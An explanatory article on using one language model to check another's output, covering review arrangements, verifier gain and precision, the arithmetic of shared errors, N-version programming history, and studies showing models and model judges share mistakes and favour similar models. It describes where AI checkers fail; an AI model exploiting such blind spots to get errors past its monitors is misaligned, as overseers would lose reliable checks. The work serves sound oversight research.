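# Using one AI model to check another: cost, shared errors and the choice of checker

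## How one model checks another

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. This lets it answer exam questions, write software and draft reports. Some of its answers are wrong, and wrong answers usually read as smoothly as right ones. People cannot check everything these systems now produce, so developers often have a language model check it, either a different model or the same one again.

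The *generator* is the model that produces the answer. The *checker* is the model that judges whether the answer is right. Papers also call it a verifier, reviewer or judge. The checker's output is its *verdict*. The simplest verdict is one word, "correct" or "incorrect", but it can also be a score, a list of faults or a rewritten answer.

Model checkers grade answers on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks researchers use to compare AI systems, when the answers are too open-ended for a program to match against a key. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists labelling examples for later training among the uses of model judges, and developers can use those labels to remove bad examples. Checkers also review code before it goes into a product. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that the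 company's Copilot tool accounts for more than one in five code reviews on its site. When a generator attempts the same problem several times, a checker can choose which attempt the user sees.

In research on text generation, using a model as judge went from rare to common in about three years. For *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) collected 14,171 papers from four conferences and kept the 3,334 that dealt with generating text. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of these used a model as judge. In 2025, 46% did, more than the 43% that used human raters, and only 16% of that year's papers compared the model's ratings with people's. Yang and colleagues also used language models to do the counting. Three models read each paper and voted, and a fourth checked the extracted details against the text. People then read 110 of the papers and agreed with the models about 95%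 of the time on whether a paper used a model judge, so the counts for model judges are probably sound.

### Three arrangements

The simplest arrangement is for a model to reread its own answer, which researchers call self-verification. After answering, the model receives a new instruction to look for mistakes, and it either confirms the answer or changes it. If the instruction arrives in the same conversation, the model can see the request, its own working and its answer. A developer can instead open a fresh session and paste in the answer, with or without the original request, so that nothing in the text shows the model that it is reading its own work.

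Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested both versions, along with reviewers from other developers, on thirty pieces of software work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with five planted errors in each. Song separates four ways a reviewer can be independent. It may not have seen the conversation that produced the work, may have no memory of earlier rounds of review, may hold a role that is not subordinate to the generator's, or may be a different model. A fresh session removes the conversation, but the model keeps its training, including anything it learned wrongly. When a model rereads its own answer and disagrees with it, no other party can settle the disagreement, so the later answer normally stands.

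When people talk about one AI checking another, most mean review by a second model, which receives the question and the generator's answer. The form of its verdict determines what happens next. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), the checker reasoned in writing and then judged the answer "correct" or "incorrect", without supplying an answer of its own. In one experiment, the generator tried again after each rejection, up to ten times, and its last attempt stood if the checker accepted none.

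Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, gave the second model more power by making its answer final. They told it that the first model's answer might be right or wrong, and that it should keep a correct answer, repair an incorrect one, and write out a complete solution in both cases. Microsoft's Researcher, an assistant that writes research reports, has a similar default mode. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, OpenAI's GPT writes the report and Anthropic's Claude then gives it a second pass for structure, completeness and citations. gauravanand (2026), in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a post on Microsoft's blog, reports that this raised factual accuracy by 2.58 points on a benchmark of 100 research tasks. GPT-5.2, which belongs to the same family as the model that writes the drafts, did the scoring.

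A developer can also leave disagreements to a person. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents search a code change for bugs in parallel. A further step filters out false alarms, and the remaining findings appear as comments on the change. A human engineer still decides whether to approve it.

In the remaining arrangement, two models answer the same question without seeing each other's work, and the system then compares their answers. A short program can do this if the answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters. If the answers match, the system accepts them. If they differ, at least one is wrong, but the mismatch does not show which, so a rule, a further model or a person has to choose between them. Researcher also offers this arrangement, under the name Model Council. GPT and Claude each write a full report, and a judge model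 summarises where the reports agree and diverge, because no program can compare them for substance. Microsoft keeps both reports and leaves the choice to the user. If both models make the same mistake, the comparison does not detect it. This is *false agreement*, in which two models accept the same false claim, and it can also happen when one model reviews the other's work.

Two models can give different results depending on whether one reviews the other's solution or both solve the problem separately. Zhang and Shrestha give the example of a question asking how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, and there are eleven. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, left 31 off its list of primes and answered 10. Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, answered 11 when it worked alone. But when Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama's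 solution, it worked out the correct upper limit, copied the list that stopped at 29, and answered 10. Comparing the two models' separate answers would have exposed the error. This is a single question, chosen to illustrate the point, but it shows that a checker can repeat an error when it reads the other model's answer first.

Researchers also sort checks by how closely the two models are related. A *model family* is a group of models from one developer that share a base design and much of their training, often in several sizes. Lu and colleagues compare self-verification with checks inside a family and with *cross-family verification*, where the checker comes from another family. They count a model before and after further training as two families, so some of their cross-family pairs share a developer and most of their training data.

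### How to measure a checker

Suppose a checker gives plain verdicts and someone knows the right answers. Two numbers then describe its behaviour. The *true positive rate* is the share of right answers that it accepts. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Neither of these is quite what a user wants to know, which is how far to trust an answer that has passed. That is the *precision*: of the answers the checker accepts, the share that are right. Precision depends on the generator as well. If the generator is right with frequency *a*, and the checker has true positive rate *t* and false acceptance rate *f*, then

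$$\text{precision} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f}$$

$$\text{verifier gain} = \text{precision} - a$$

Lu and colleagues introduced verifier gain as a measure of what the checker adds to the generator. Take a generator that is right 60% of the time and a checker that accepts 90% of right answers. The result then turns on how many wrong answers get through. For 1,000 answers:

| | Checker accepts 50% of wrong answers | Checker accepts 20% of wrong answers |
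|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 540 | 540 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 200 | 80 |
| All answers accepted | 740 | 620 |
| Precision | 73% | 87% |
| Verifier gain | 13 points | 27 points |

Both checkers reject 60 right answers, so the difference in precision comes entirely from their false acceptance rates. Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are 3 to 2, or 1.5. Acceptance multiplies these odds by *t/f*, which is 1.8 for one checker and 4.5 for the other. If a checker accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones, the factor is 1 and the check does not improve precision, however confident its verdicts sound.

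The accuracy of a checker's verdicts can be misleading. If a generator is right 95% of the time, a checker that approves every answer will also be right 95% of the time, even though it catches no errors.

What the system does with rejected answers also matters. If it discards them or passes them to a person, precision is exactly the accuracy of the accepted answers. If it sends the generator back until an answer passes, verifier gain is a forecast of the improvement in accuracy. Lu and colleagues tested that forecast on 144 pairings of generator and checker, and predicted and actual gains matched more closely as they raised the limit from three attempts to ten. But an average can hide the fact that resampling helps on questions the generator sometimes gets right, not on those it always gets wrong. If the 60% generator is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, more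 attempts at the rest produce only more wrong answers until the checker accepts one, and the final accuracy is still 60%.

Lu and colleagues use "false positive" to mean a wrong answer that the checker accepted. In bug-hunting, the term means nearly the opposite, a complaint about code that was fine. Anthropic reports that its engineers mark fewer than 1% of its review findings as incorrect. That is a good record on false alarms, but it doesn't measure the bugs that the review missed, which a false acceptance rate would count. Researchers can count the misses by planting errors, as Song did.

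Verifier gain does not apply to a reviewer that rewrites the answer instead of accepting or rejecting it. A fair test of such a reviewer compares the final answers with the generator's own and with those of the stronger model working alone. Zhang and Shrestha show why the second comparison is needed. When Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics, accuracy was 33.2 points higher than Llama's alone but 6.4 points lower than Qwen's alone. The large gain over Llama came from using a reviewer that was better at mathematics.

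### Checks that do not rest on a model's judgement

Some answers can be checked without a language model. A unit test runs code on a known input and compares the output with the expected one. A proof checker, such as Lean, confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. A database lookup shows whether a cited paper exists. A few lines of code can tell whether a completed Sudoku grid obeys the rules, even if the puzzle took hours to solve. These checks are deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same verdict every time, and they do not depend on anything a language model has learned.

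Research on model checkers depends on checks that don't use a model, because nobody can compute a false acceptance rate without knowing which answers are wrong. Zhang and Shrestha graded code with unit tests and graded mathematics by testing whether two expressions were equivalent. They never used a model as the grader. Lu and colleagues also chose tasks with definite answers. The figures from both studies therefore come from the kind of task where a model checker is least necessary.

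Outside such tasks, a deterministic check usually settles a narrower question than the one the user asked. Code can pass all its tests and still fail on an untested input. A lookup can confirm that a paper exists, but not that it supports the sentence that cites it. Lean can guarantee that a formal statement follows from its axioms, but a person still has to judge whether the statement captures the intended theorem. No deterministic check can establish whether a summary is fair or a plan is wise.

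Where an exact check is available, though, people often skip it. Databox's *Using AI You Don't Trust* (2026), a survey of just over 100 business users, found that 37% had asked a different AI the same question in the previous month, while 23% had recomputed the numbers from the source data. Databox also showed respondents a flawed AI-written summary beside the underlying data. Those who recompute from the source found nearly three times as many real errors as those who ask a second AI. The sample is small, Databox sells software that connects AI to company data, and people who recompute may be more careful to begin with. Still, the result is what one would expect if two models can misread the same table in the same way.

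### Two requirements and an objection

For the remaining questions, which a model has to judge, the usual advice is to pick a checker that is about as capable as the generator but is a different model.

The argument for using a different model as the checker is that a model is bad at noticing mistakes it would make itself. When both models make mistakes on the same questions, the false acceptance rate rises. *Comparable capability* means that both models solve the same kind of task at about the same rate when each works alone. The argument for it is that a weak checker may be unable to follow the answer. It may then accept errors, or reject good work that it does not understand, which lowers the true positive rate.

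*Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) describes a system in which one model translates written laboratory procedures into instructions for robotic equipment and another validates the translation. The paper attributes the system's low failure rate to the models' different training data and architecture, provided that the validator is capable enough to find the errors.

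A model from a different company may still make the same mistakes. Databox argues that the second AI has learned from the same body of text and invents the same kinds of facts. Whether the checker needs comparable capability depends on the task, since recognising a good answer can take less skill than producing one, as with the Sudoku grid.

A checker as strong as the generator tends to cost about as much to run, and it runs on every answer, including those that were already correct. Zhang and Shrestha found that review cost 2.6 to 2.8 times as much as a single call to the stronger model. A developer could instead spend that money on a better generator, more attempts at each problem, writing tests, or an hour of a person's time, so a second strong model has to catch enough errors to beat those alternatives.

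## The arithmetic of two models failing together

Suppose two models judge the same list of false claims without seeing each other's verdicts. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) treats this as the cleanest setting for studying false agreement, because neither model can copy the other's solution. The two models' error rates and the correlation between their errors determine how often both accept the same false claim.

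### From error rates to false agreement

Pick a false claim at random. Let $E_1$ be 1 if the first model accepts it and 0 if it doesn't, and define $E_2$ the same way for the second model. The average of $E_1$ over all the false claims is $p_1$, the first model's error rate. (On a list of false claims, this is the same as its false acceptance rate.) The product $E_1E_2$ is 1 only when both models accept, so its average is the rate of false agreement, FA. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here gives

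$$\text{Cov}(E_1,E_2) = \text{FA} - p_1p_2$$

To get the correlation, $\rho$, divide the covariance by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so

$$\text{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\,\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The term $p_1p_2$ is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The rest arises because the models tend to err on the same claims. The formula is an identity, so it holds for any two judges and any list of claims, whatever the reason for the overlap.

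The error rates limit false agreement even if nobody knows $\rho$. Two models can't both accept more false claims than the more accurate one accepts by itself. And if the error rates add up to more than 100%, some overlap is unavoidable: models that accept 70% and 60% of false claims must both accept at least 30%. These limits are the *Fréchet bounds*:

$$\text{FA} \le \min(p_1,p_2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{FA} \ge \max(0,\,p_1+p_2-1)$$

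The upper bound leads to a measure of how useful the second model is. *Coverage* is the share of the more accurate model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{FA}}{\min(p_1,p_2)}$$

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, false agreement is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.3, the second term of the formula adds 0.3 × 0.300 × 0.218, or about 2 percentage points, which brings the total to about 2.5%. False agreement can't exceed 5%, the lower of the two error rates.

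| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Coverage | 90% | 51% | 0% |
| Share of the 10% model's errors that the 5% model repeats | 5% | 25% | 50% |

Each model has the same accuracy in every column, but false agreement varies tenfold. The last row comes closest to one model reviewing another's work. If the less accurate model were the generator, that row would show the checker's false acceptance rate.

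The share of jointly accepted claims that are false also depends on how many of the claims are true. Suppose that 1,000 true claims are added to the 1,000 false ones and, for simplicity, that both models accept every true claim. With independent errors, the models jointly accept 1,005 claims, of which 0.5% are false. The false share rises to 2.4% with a correlation of 0.3 and to 4.8% with the greatest possible overlap. The more accurate model alone would also accept 1,050 claims, 4.8% of them false, so at the greatest overlap the second model's agreement adds no information. If only 100 of the claims were true, the false shares in the same three cases would be 5%, 20% and 33%, so agreement between these two models would be weak evidence on a list of mostly false claims.

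An observer without an answer key can see that two models agree, but not whether they are both right or both wrong. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and an observer can detect it without knowing which claim is true. The number of such cases is a minimum for false agreement, because it leaves out cases where both models accept only the false claim. Without an answer key, those cases look the same as ones where both models are right.

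### Accuracy against correlation

Correlation figures are easy to misread because the maximum is below 1 when two models have different error rates. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the models can share at most half of the less accurate model's errors, so $\rho$ cannot go above 0.69. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore 44% of the way from independent errors to the worst case, where every error by the more accurate model is shared.

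A developer who chooses a checker because it differs from the generator usually gets a different error rate too. Suppose the developer replaces the 5% model with one that accepts 15% of false claims but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the generator's. False agreement becomes 1.5% plus 1.1%, or 2.6%, slightly more than before. Coverage rises from 51% to 74% even though false agreement has not fallen, because the more accurate model in the new pair has an error rate of 10% rather than 5%, so there are twice as many errors to expose. Coverage is therefore a poor way to compare pairs unless the more accurate model in each pair has about the same error rate.

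Gorbett and colleagues remark that the correlation term is often small beside the independent one, which is true of models that make many mistakes. If two models each accept 30% of false claims, a correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises the share of false claims that both accept from 9% to 15%. If each accepts only 1%, the same correlation raises that share from 0.01% to 0.31%, a factor of about 31. Assuming independence can therefore cause a larger relative error when the models are more accurate. Engineers trying to build extremely reliable software encountered this problem in the 1980s.

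### Programs written apart

In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write the same program separately. The system runs all N versions on each input and takes the majority's answer. Some systems used two versions and took a safe action when they disagreed. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes the Airbus A310's slat and flap control, which disconnected if its two programs' outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways turned signals in the Gothenburg area red when two programs gave different results.

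The approach was attractive because if each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on one in a million. Some advocates went further and concluded that developers could test two versions by comparing their outputs and taking agreement as proof that both were right. One proposal was to buy programs by mail from hobbyists.

In a 1986 paper, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption. They gave 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar points, check fifteen geometric conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students all wrote in Pascal and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for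 each version so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

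In the paper, version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 of the million inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on 936. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3, but there were 323. Version 20 failed on every input that version 8 failed on, so joint failure was at its Fréchet ceiling, even though the two programs came from opposite sides of the country. Version 24, also from California, failed 260 times but never at the same time as any of the nine Virginia versions, and nobody could have known beforehand which pairs would fail together and which would not.

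Some of the shared faults were misunderstandings of mathematics. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

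### The dispute over the result

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had measured a casual classroom exercise, without the rules for development and communication that the method requires, and that the testing was inadequate. They also cited a contrasting result from a UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages, in which the developers removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair.

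In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted faults, when only failures bear on independence. Two different faults, in unrelated parts of two programs, can make both fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson could find no sign that the study had tested for independence. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification had fixed so much of the design that its versions were practically the same program, so comparing them would reveal few faults. A NASA project with four universities and twenty programs used a method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in that analysis.

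Mark Joseph, another critic, objected that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the versions are wrong in the same way. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has also failed, which is a fair reply for an aircraft. The objection matters more for language models than it did for the experiment, because a person using two models as a check is often content with a warning, and two different wrong answers provide one. The rate of joint failure is therefore an upper limit on the rate of false agreement. The two rates are equal when the models judge true-or-false claims, because there is only one way to be wrong. The anti-missile programs gave 241 yes-or-no outputs for each input, so two programs that got the same output wrong necessarily agreed on it.

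Knight and Leveson's actual conclusion, that failures were not independent for this problem, survives the criticism. A second or third version can still be useful. Their reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for groups of three, a seventeenfold improvement. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that some of the three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. A later study from the critics' side, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic.

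### Why some inputs defeat everyone

Programs written by people who never speak to each other can fail on the same inputs simply because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) formalized this as a theorem in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They imagine a large population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the share of them whose program would fail on it, which Littlewood and colleagues call the difficulty of the input. Programs by two programmers chosen at random fail independently on any given input, so the chance that both fail on it is $\theta(x)^2$.

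Users, however, meet many inputs. The chance of joint failure on an input chosen at random is the average of $\theta(x)^2$, and the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

Here $p$ is the average difficulty, which equals the average failure rate of a single program. Suppose each program has no chance of failing on half the inputs and a 0.2 chance on the other, harder half. Each program then fails 10% of the time overall, and if their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail 1% of the time. But they can fail together only on the hard half, where this happens 4% of the time, so the overall rate is 2%. Once one program has failed, the input must come from the hard half, so the other program has a 20% chance of failing.

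Since a variance is never negative, the programs fail together at least as often as independent programs would, and exactly as often only if every input is equally hard. In the example the variance is 0.01, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.11 in the false agreement formula. That correlation comes entirely from mixing easy and hard inputs, because within the hard half the programs fail independently. A correlation measured on a benchmark likewise depends partly on the benchmark, so adding a batch of easy questions can change it even if neither model changes.

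Two programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, even when each rarely fails. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a hypothetical distribution that they thought realistic, in which 98.98% of inputs cause no failures and no input causes more than a tenth of programmers' programs to fail. A single program then fails about twice in 10,000 runs. Their figures imply that two programs fail together about six times per million runs, roughly 145 times the rate expected under independence, although the correlation between their failures is only 0.03.

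The theorem concerns averages over all the programs that people might have written, so it cannot be used to predict what two particular programs will do. They may fail on entirely different inputs, as version 24 and its Virginia counterparts did, or one may fail only on inputs where the other also fails, as happened with versions 8 and 20. The false agreement formula applies directly to a particular pair, using that pair's correlation.

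### Doing better than independence

Eckhardt and Lee's programmers all draw on the same stock of methods, so they all find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if a manager makes the teams work differently, for instance with other programming languages or other ways of testing. Each method, A or B, then has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

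$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \text{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than independent programs would. In each row of this table, each method fails on 10% of inputs overall.

| A's failure chance on each half of the inputs | B's failure chance on each half | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
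| 0 and 20% | 0 and 20% | 2% |
| 10% and 10% | 10% and 10% | 1% |
| 5% and 15% | 15% and 5% | 0.75% |
| 0 and 20% | 20% and 0 | 0% |

Littlewood and colleagues report in their review that Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of real programs. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative for an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which the review calls a rather contrived case. Using two methods is still an improvement when the covariance is positive, provided that it is smaller than the variance that a single method would give and that method B is no worse than A. If B is much less reliable, an A–B pair can fail together more often than two programs that both use A. Swapping a 5% checker for a more different 15% one involves the same trade-off.

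A newer study, *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026), compared thousands of old human solutions to three small programming problems with programs from 14 language models. On one of the problems, some pairs of a human program and a model's program failed together less often than independence predicts, because many inputs that were hard for the human programs were easy for those from commercial models. On about three-quarters of the test inputs, roughly 43% of the human programs failed, but only 2.5% of the commercial models' programs did. Programs from smaller, downloadable models mostly failed on the same inputs as the human programs. The study's most extreme ratios are based on very few failing programs, and the researchers warn against reading much into them.

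### What carries over to language models

Shared difficulty also affects programs written by AI. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the anti-missile experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running software. Combining 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Over a million inputs, 27 of the programs never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

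Most of the problems came from two of the fifteen conditions, both about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them when they form a long, flat triangle. In 158 pairs of programs from different coding tools, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures by about two-thirds.

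The two studies seem to disagree about whether it helps to write the versions in different programming languages. Almeida and colleagues found that it often brought failures closer to independence, while Ron and colleagues found that 81 of 146 pairs in different languages failed on identical inputs. The results probably differ because the mistakes were of different kinds. Switching languages can prevent an error specific to the old one, such as a number overflowing its storage, but a wrong idea about circles would cause the same error in Python and Rust. If so, changing the method helps only when the change addresses the cause of the error, and using a different company's model doesn't guarantee that. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models (2026)* makes a similar point about a model's provider, architecture and size.

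Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that programs are developed independently, so for a given input, one programmer's failure does not change the probability of another's. This assumption does not hold for language models, because they share much of their training text, and models of one family share far more. If two related models have both learned the same false date, they fail together on it more often than the question's average difficulty across all models would suggest. Assuming independence therefore understates how often closely related models fail together.

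An ordinary program that gets an input wrong will get it wrong every time, so an identical copy is useless as a check. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, extended the theory to components of this sort, using the example of cooling pumps that may fail today in conditions where they worked yesterday. Suppose a model gets 5% of questions wrong every time and another 10% wrong half the time. Its error rate is 10%, and two separate attempts are both wrong on 7.5% of questions, because a second attempt helps only with the questions the model sometimes gets right.

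Reviewing most plainly breaks the assumption that the two models work in isolation. Knight and Leveson forbade their students to talk to each other, whereas a reviewer normally begins by reading the other model's answer. In Zhang and Shrestha's example about divisors, reading that answer was enough to make Qwen3-8B repeat a mistake it had avoided when working alone. The false agreement formula still holds for a reviewer, but the correlation may be higher than the one measured when the two models work separately, as Gorbett and colleagues expect. Figures from separate judgements may therefore make review look more reliable than it is.

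Shared errors are easier to measure in language models than in aircraft software. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures in such software are independent, because they are too rare to observe. Language models fail often enough to count. If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, both would wrongly accept about 5 of 1,000 false claims if their errors were independent, and about 25 if the correlation were 0.3. Chance variation would rarely make these two cases hard to tell apart. The test needs claims with known answers, in roughly the mix of easy and hard claims that the models will meet in use.

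## How often language models make the same mistakes

A second model is less useful as a check the more its errors overlap with the generator's. Researchers have measured this overlap on tens of thousands of exam questions and found that it is large. They disagree about how much of it comes from the models and how much from the questions.

### Agreement beyond chance

Measuring how often two models give the same answer can overstate how many mistakes they share, because accurate models agree on the right answers. If two models have independent errors and are each right on 90% of four-option questions, they give the same answer 81% of the time. Two independent models that are each right half the time agree on only 33%. The mistakes overlap no more than chance would produce in either pair.

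One remedy is to look only at the questions that both models get wrong and count how often their wrong answers match. If each picked at random among three wrong options, they would match a third of the time. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used this measure. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, kept all the questions and subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They named the result Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

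$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

For two models with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ on questions with $k$ options,

$$\text{chance agreement} = a_1a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1}$$

This adds the chance that both models are right to the chance that both choose the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 means complete agreement.

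In two invented pairs of models, each model answers 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, so chance agreement is 65.3% for both pairs.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 700 | 640 |
| Exactly one right | 200 | 320 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 60 | 36 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 40 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 76% | 68% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 90% |
| Error correlation | 0.38 | 0 |
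| CAPA | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Pair B makes fewer identical mistakes than pair A, even though its models agree more often when both are wrong, because they are seldom wrong together. Someone who compares the two models' answers would miss 60 errors with pair A and 36 with pair B. Reports of how often two models agree when both are wrong therefore also need to include how often both are wrong.

The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model gives to every option. If one model gives an answer 51% and another gives it 49%, their top answers may differ even though their probabilities are nearly the same. CAPA also works with top answers alone, as in the table.

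### Two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues took their data from two leaderboards, public tables that rank models by benchmark score. Hugging Face, a site where developers share downloadable models, supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 exam-style questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM supplied answers from 71 models, many commercial, to 14,042 four-option questions.

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face's questions and 60% of the time on HELM's. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 12.7% and 33% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face exceeded the random rate, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. That rate is easy to exceed, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an option close to the right answer may especially attract accurate models.

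When both models in a pair were wrong, some pairs almost always gave the same answer. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which also handles images, matched on 97% of these questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 matched on 99.87%, although they come from different companies and Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. A developer who paired those two would have had almost no independent check on the questions both got wrong.

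The researchers ran a regression to see which pairs of models agree most. A regression estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often two models agree when both are wrong. Its last row adds up the regression's three accuracy terms.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
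| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |

On HELM, high accuracy raised agreement about six times as much as a shared developer did. On Hugging Face, developer and architecture mattered more, probably because many of its models are modified versions of the same few originals. The published margins of error are probably too narrow, because the regression treats all 60,726 Hugging Face pairs as independent observations even though each model appears in 348 of them.

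In a smaller test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Pairs of models again tended to err in the same direction relative to human ratings, more so when both models were closer to the human ratings overall. The effect of having the same developer was too small to distinguish from zero.

Errors in the answer key could explain part of the accuracy effect. If the key is wrong, two models that give the true answer appear to share a mistake. If 3% of a key is wrong, up to half of the supposed mistakes could be right answers for a model with a measured error rate of 6%, compared with up to a tenth for a model with a rate of 30%. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), every model chose D on one question whose listed answer was B. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an audit that flagged 5.5% of the questions asking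 for rough numerical estimates. Removing them changed the average error by only about 5%, so bad keys were not the main source of shared error there. However, the 15 models in that test were small and made many real errors.

### Judges that share the mistakes

Kim and colleagues also tested using a model's answers in place of the answer key. They used the most accurate model from each developer as a judge and marked every other model right wherever it agreed with the judge. This method overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same developer, and understated the accuracy of models that were more accurate.

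An invented example shows why. A judge gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and scores two models, one weaker than itself and one stronger.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 50% | 90% |
| Gives the judge's wrong answer | 96 questions | 48 questions |
| Is right where the judge is wrong | 40 questions | 120 questions |
| Score from the judge | 55.6% | 82.8% |

A model gains credit when it repeats the judge's mistakes and loses credit when it avoids them. The weaker model is right less often where the judge is wrong, so the judge inflates its score. Even so, the judge catches most of the weaker model's errors, accepting only 96 of its 500 wrong answers (19%), compared with 48 of the stronger model's 100.

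A program did the matching for these judges, so they never read another model's answer. Goel and colleagues had nine models read and mark other models' answers. They selected 8,707 exam questions that make sense without their options, and had 39 models answer each one twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answer.

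Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Accuracy explains much of this correlation, since more capable models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. After Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.45 for the four largest judges and between 0.60 and 0.65 for the five smaller ones, and it was statistically significant for all nine.

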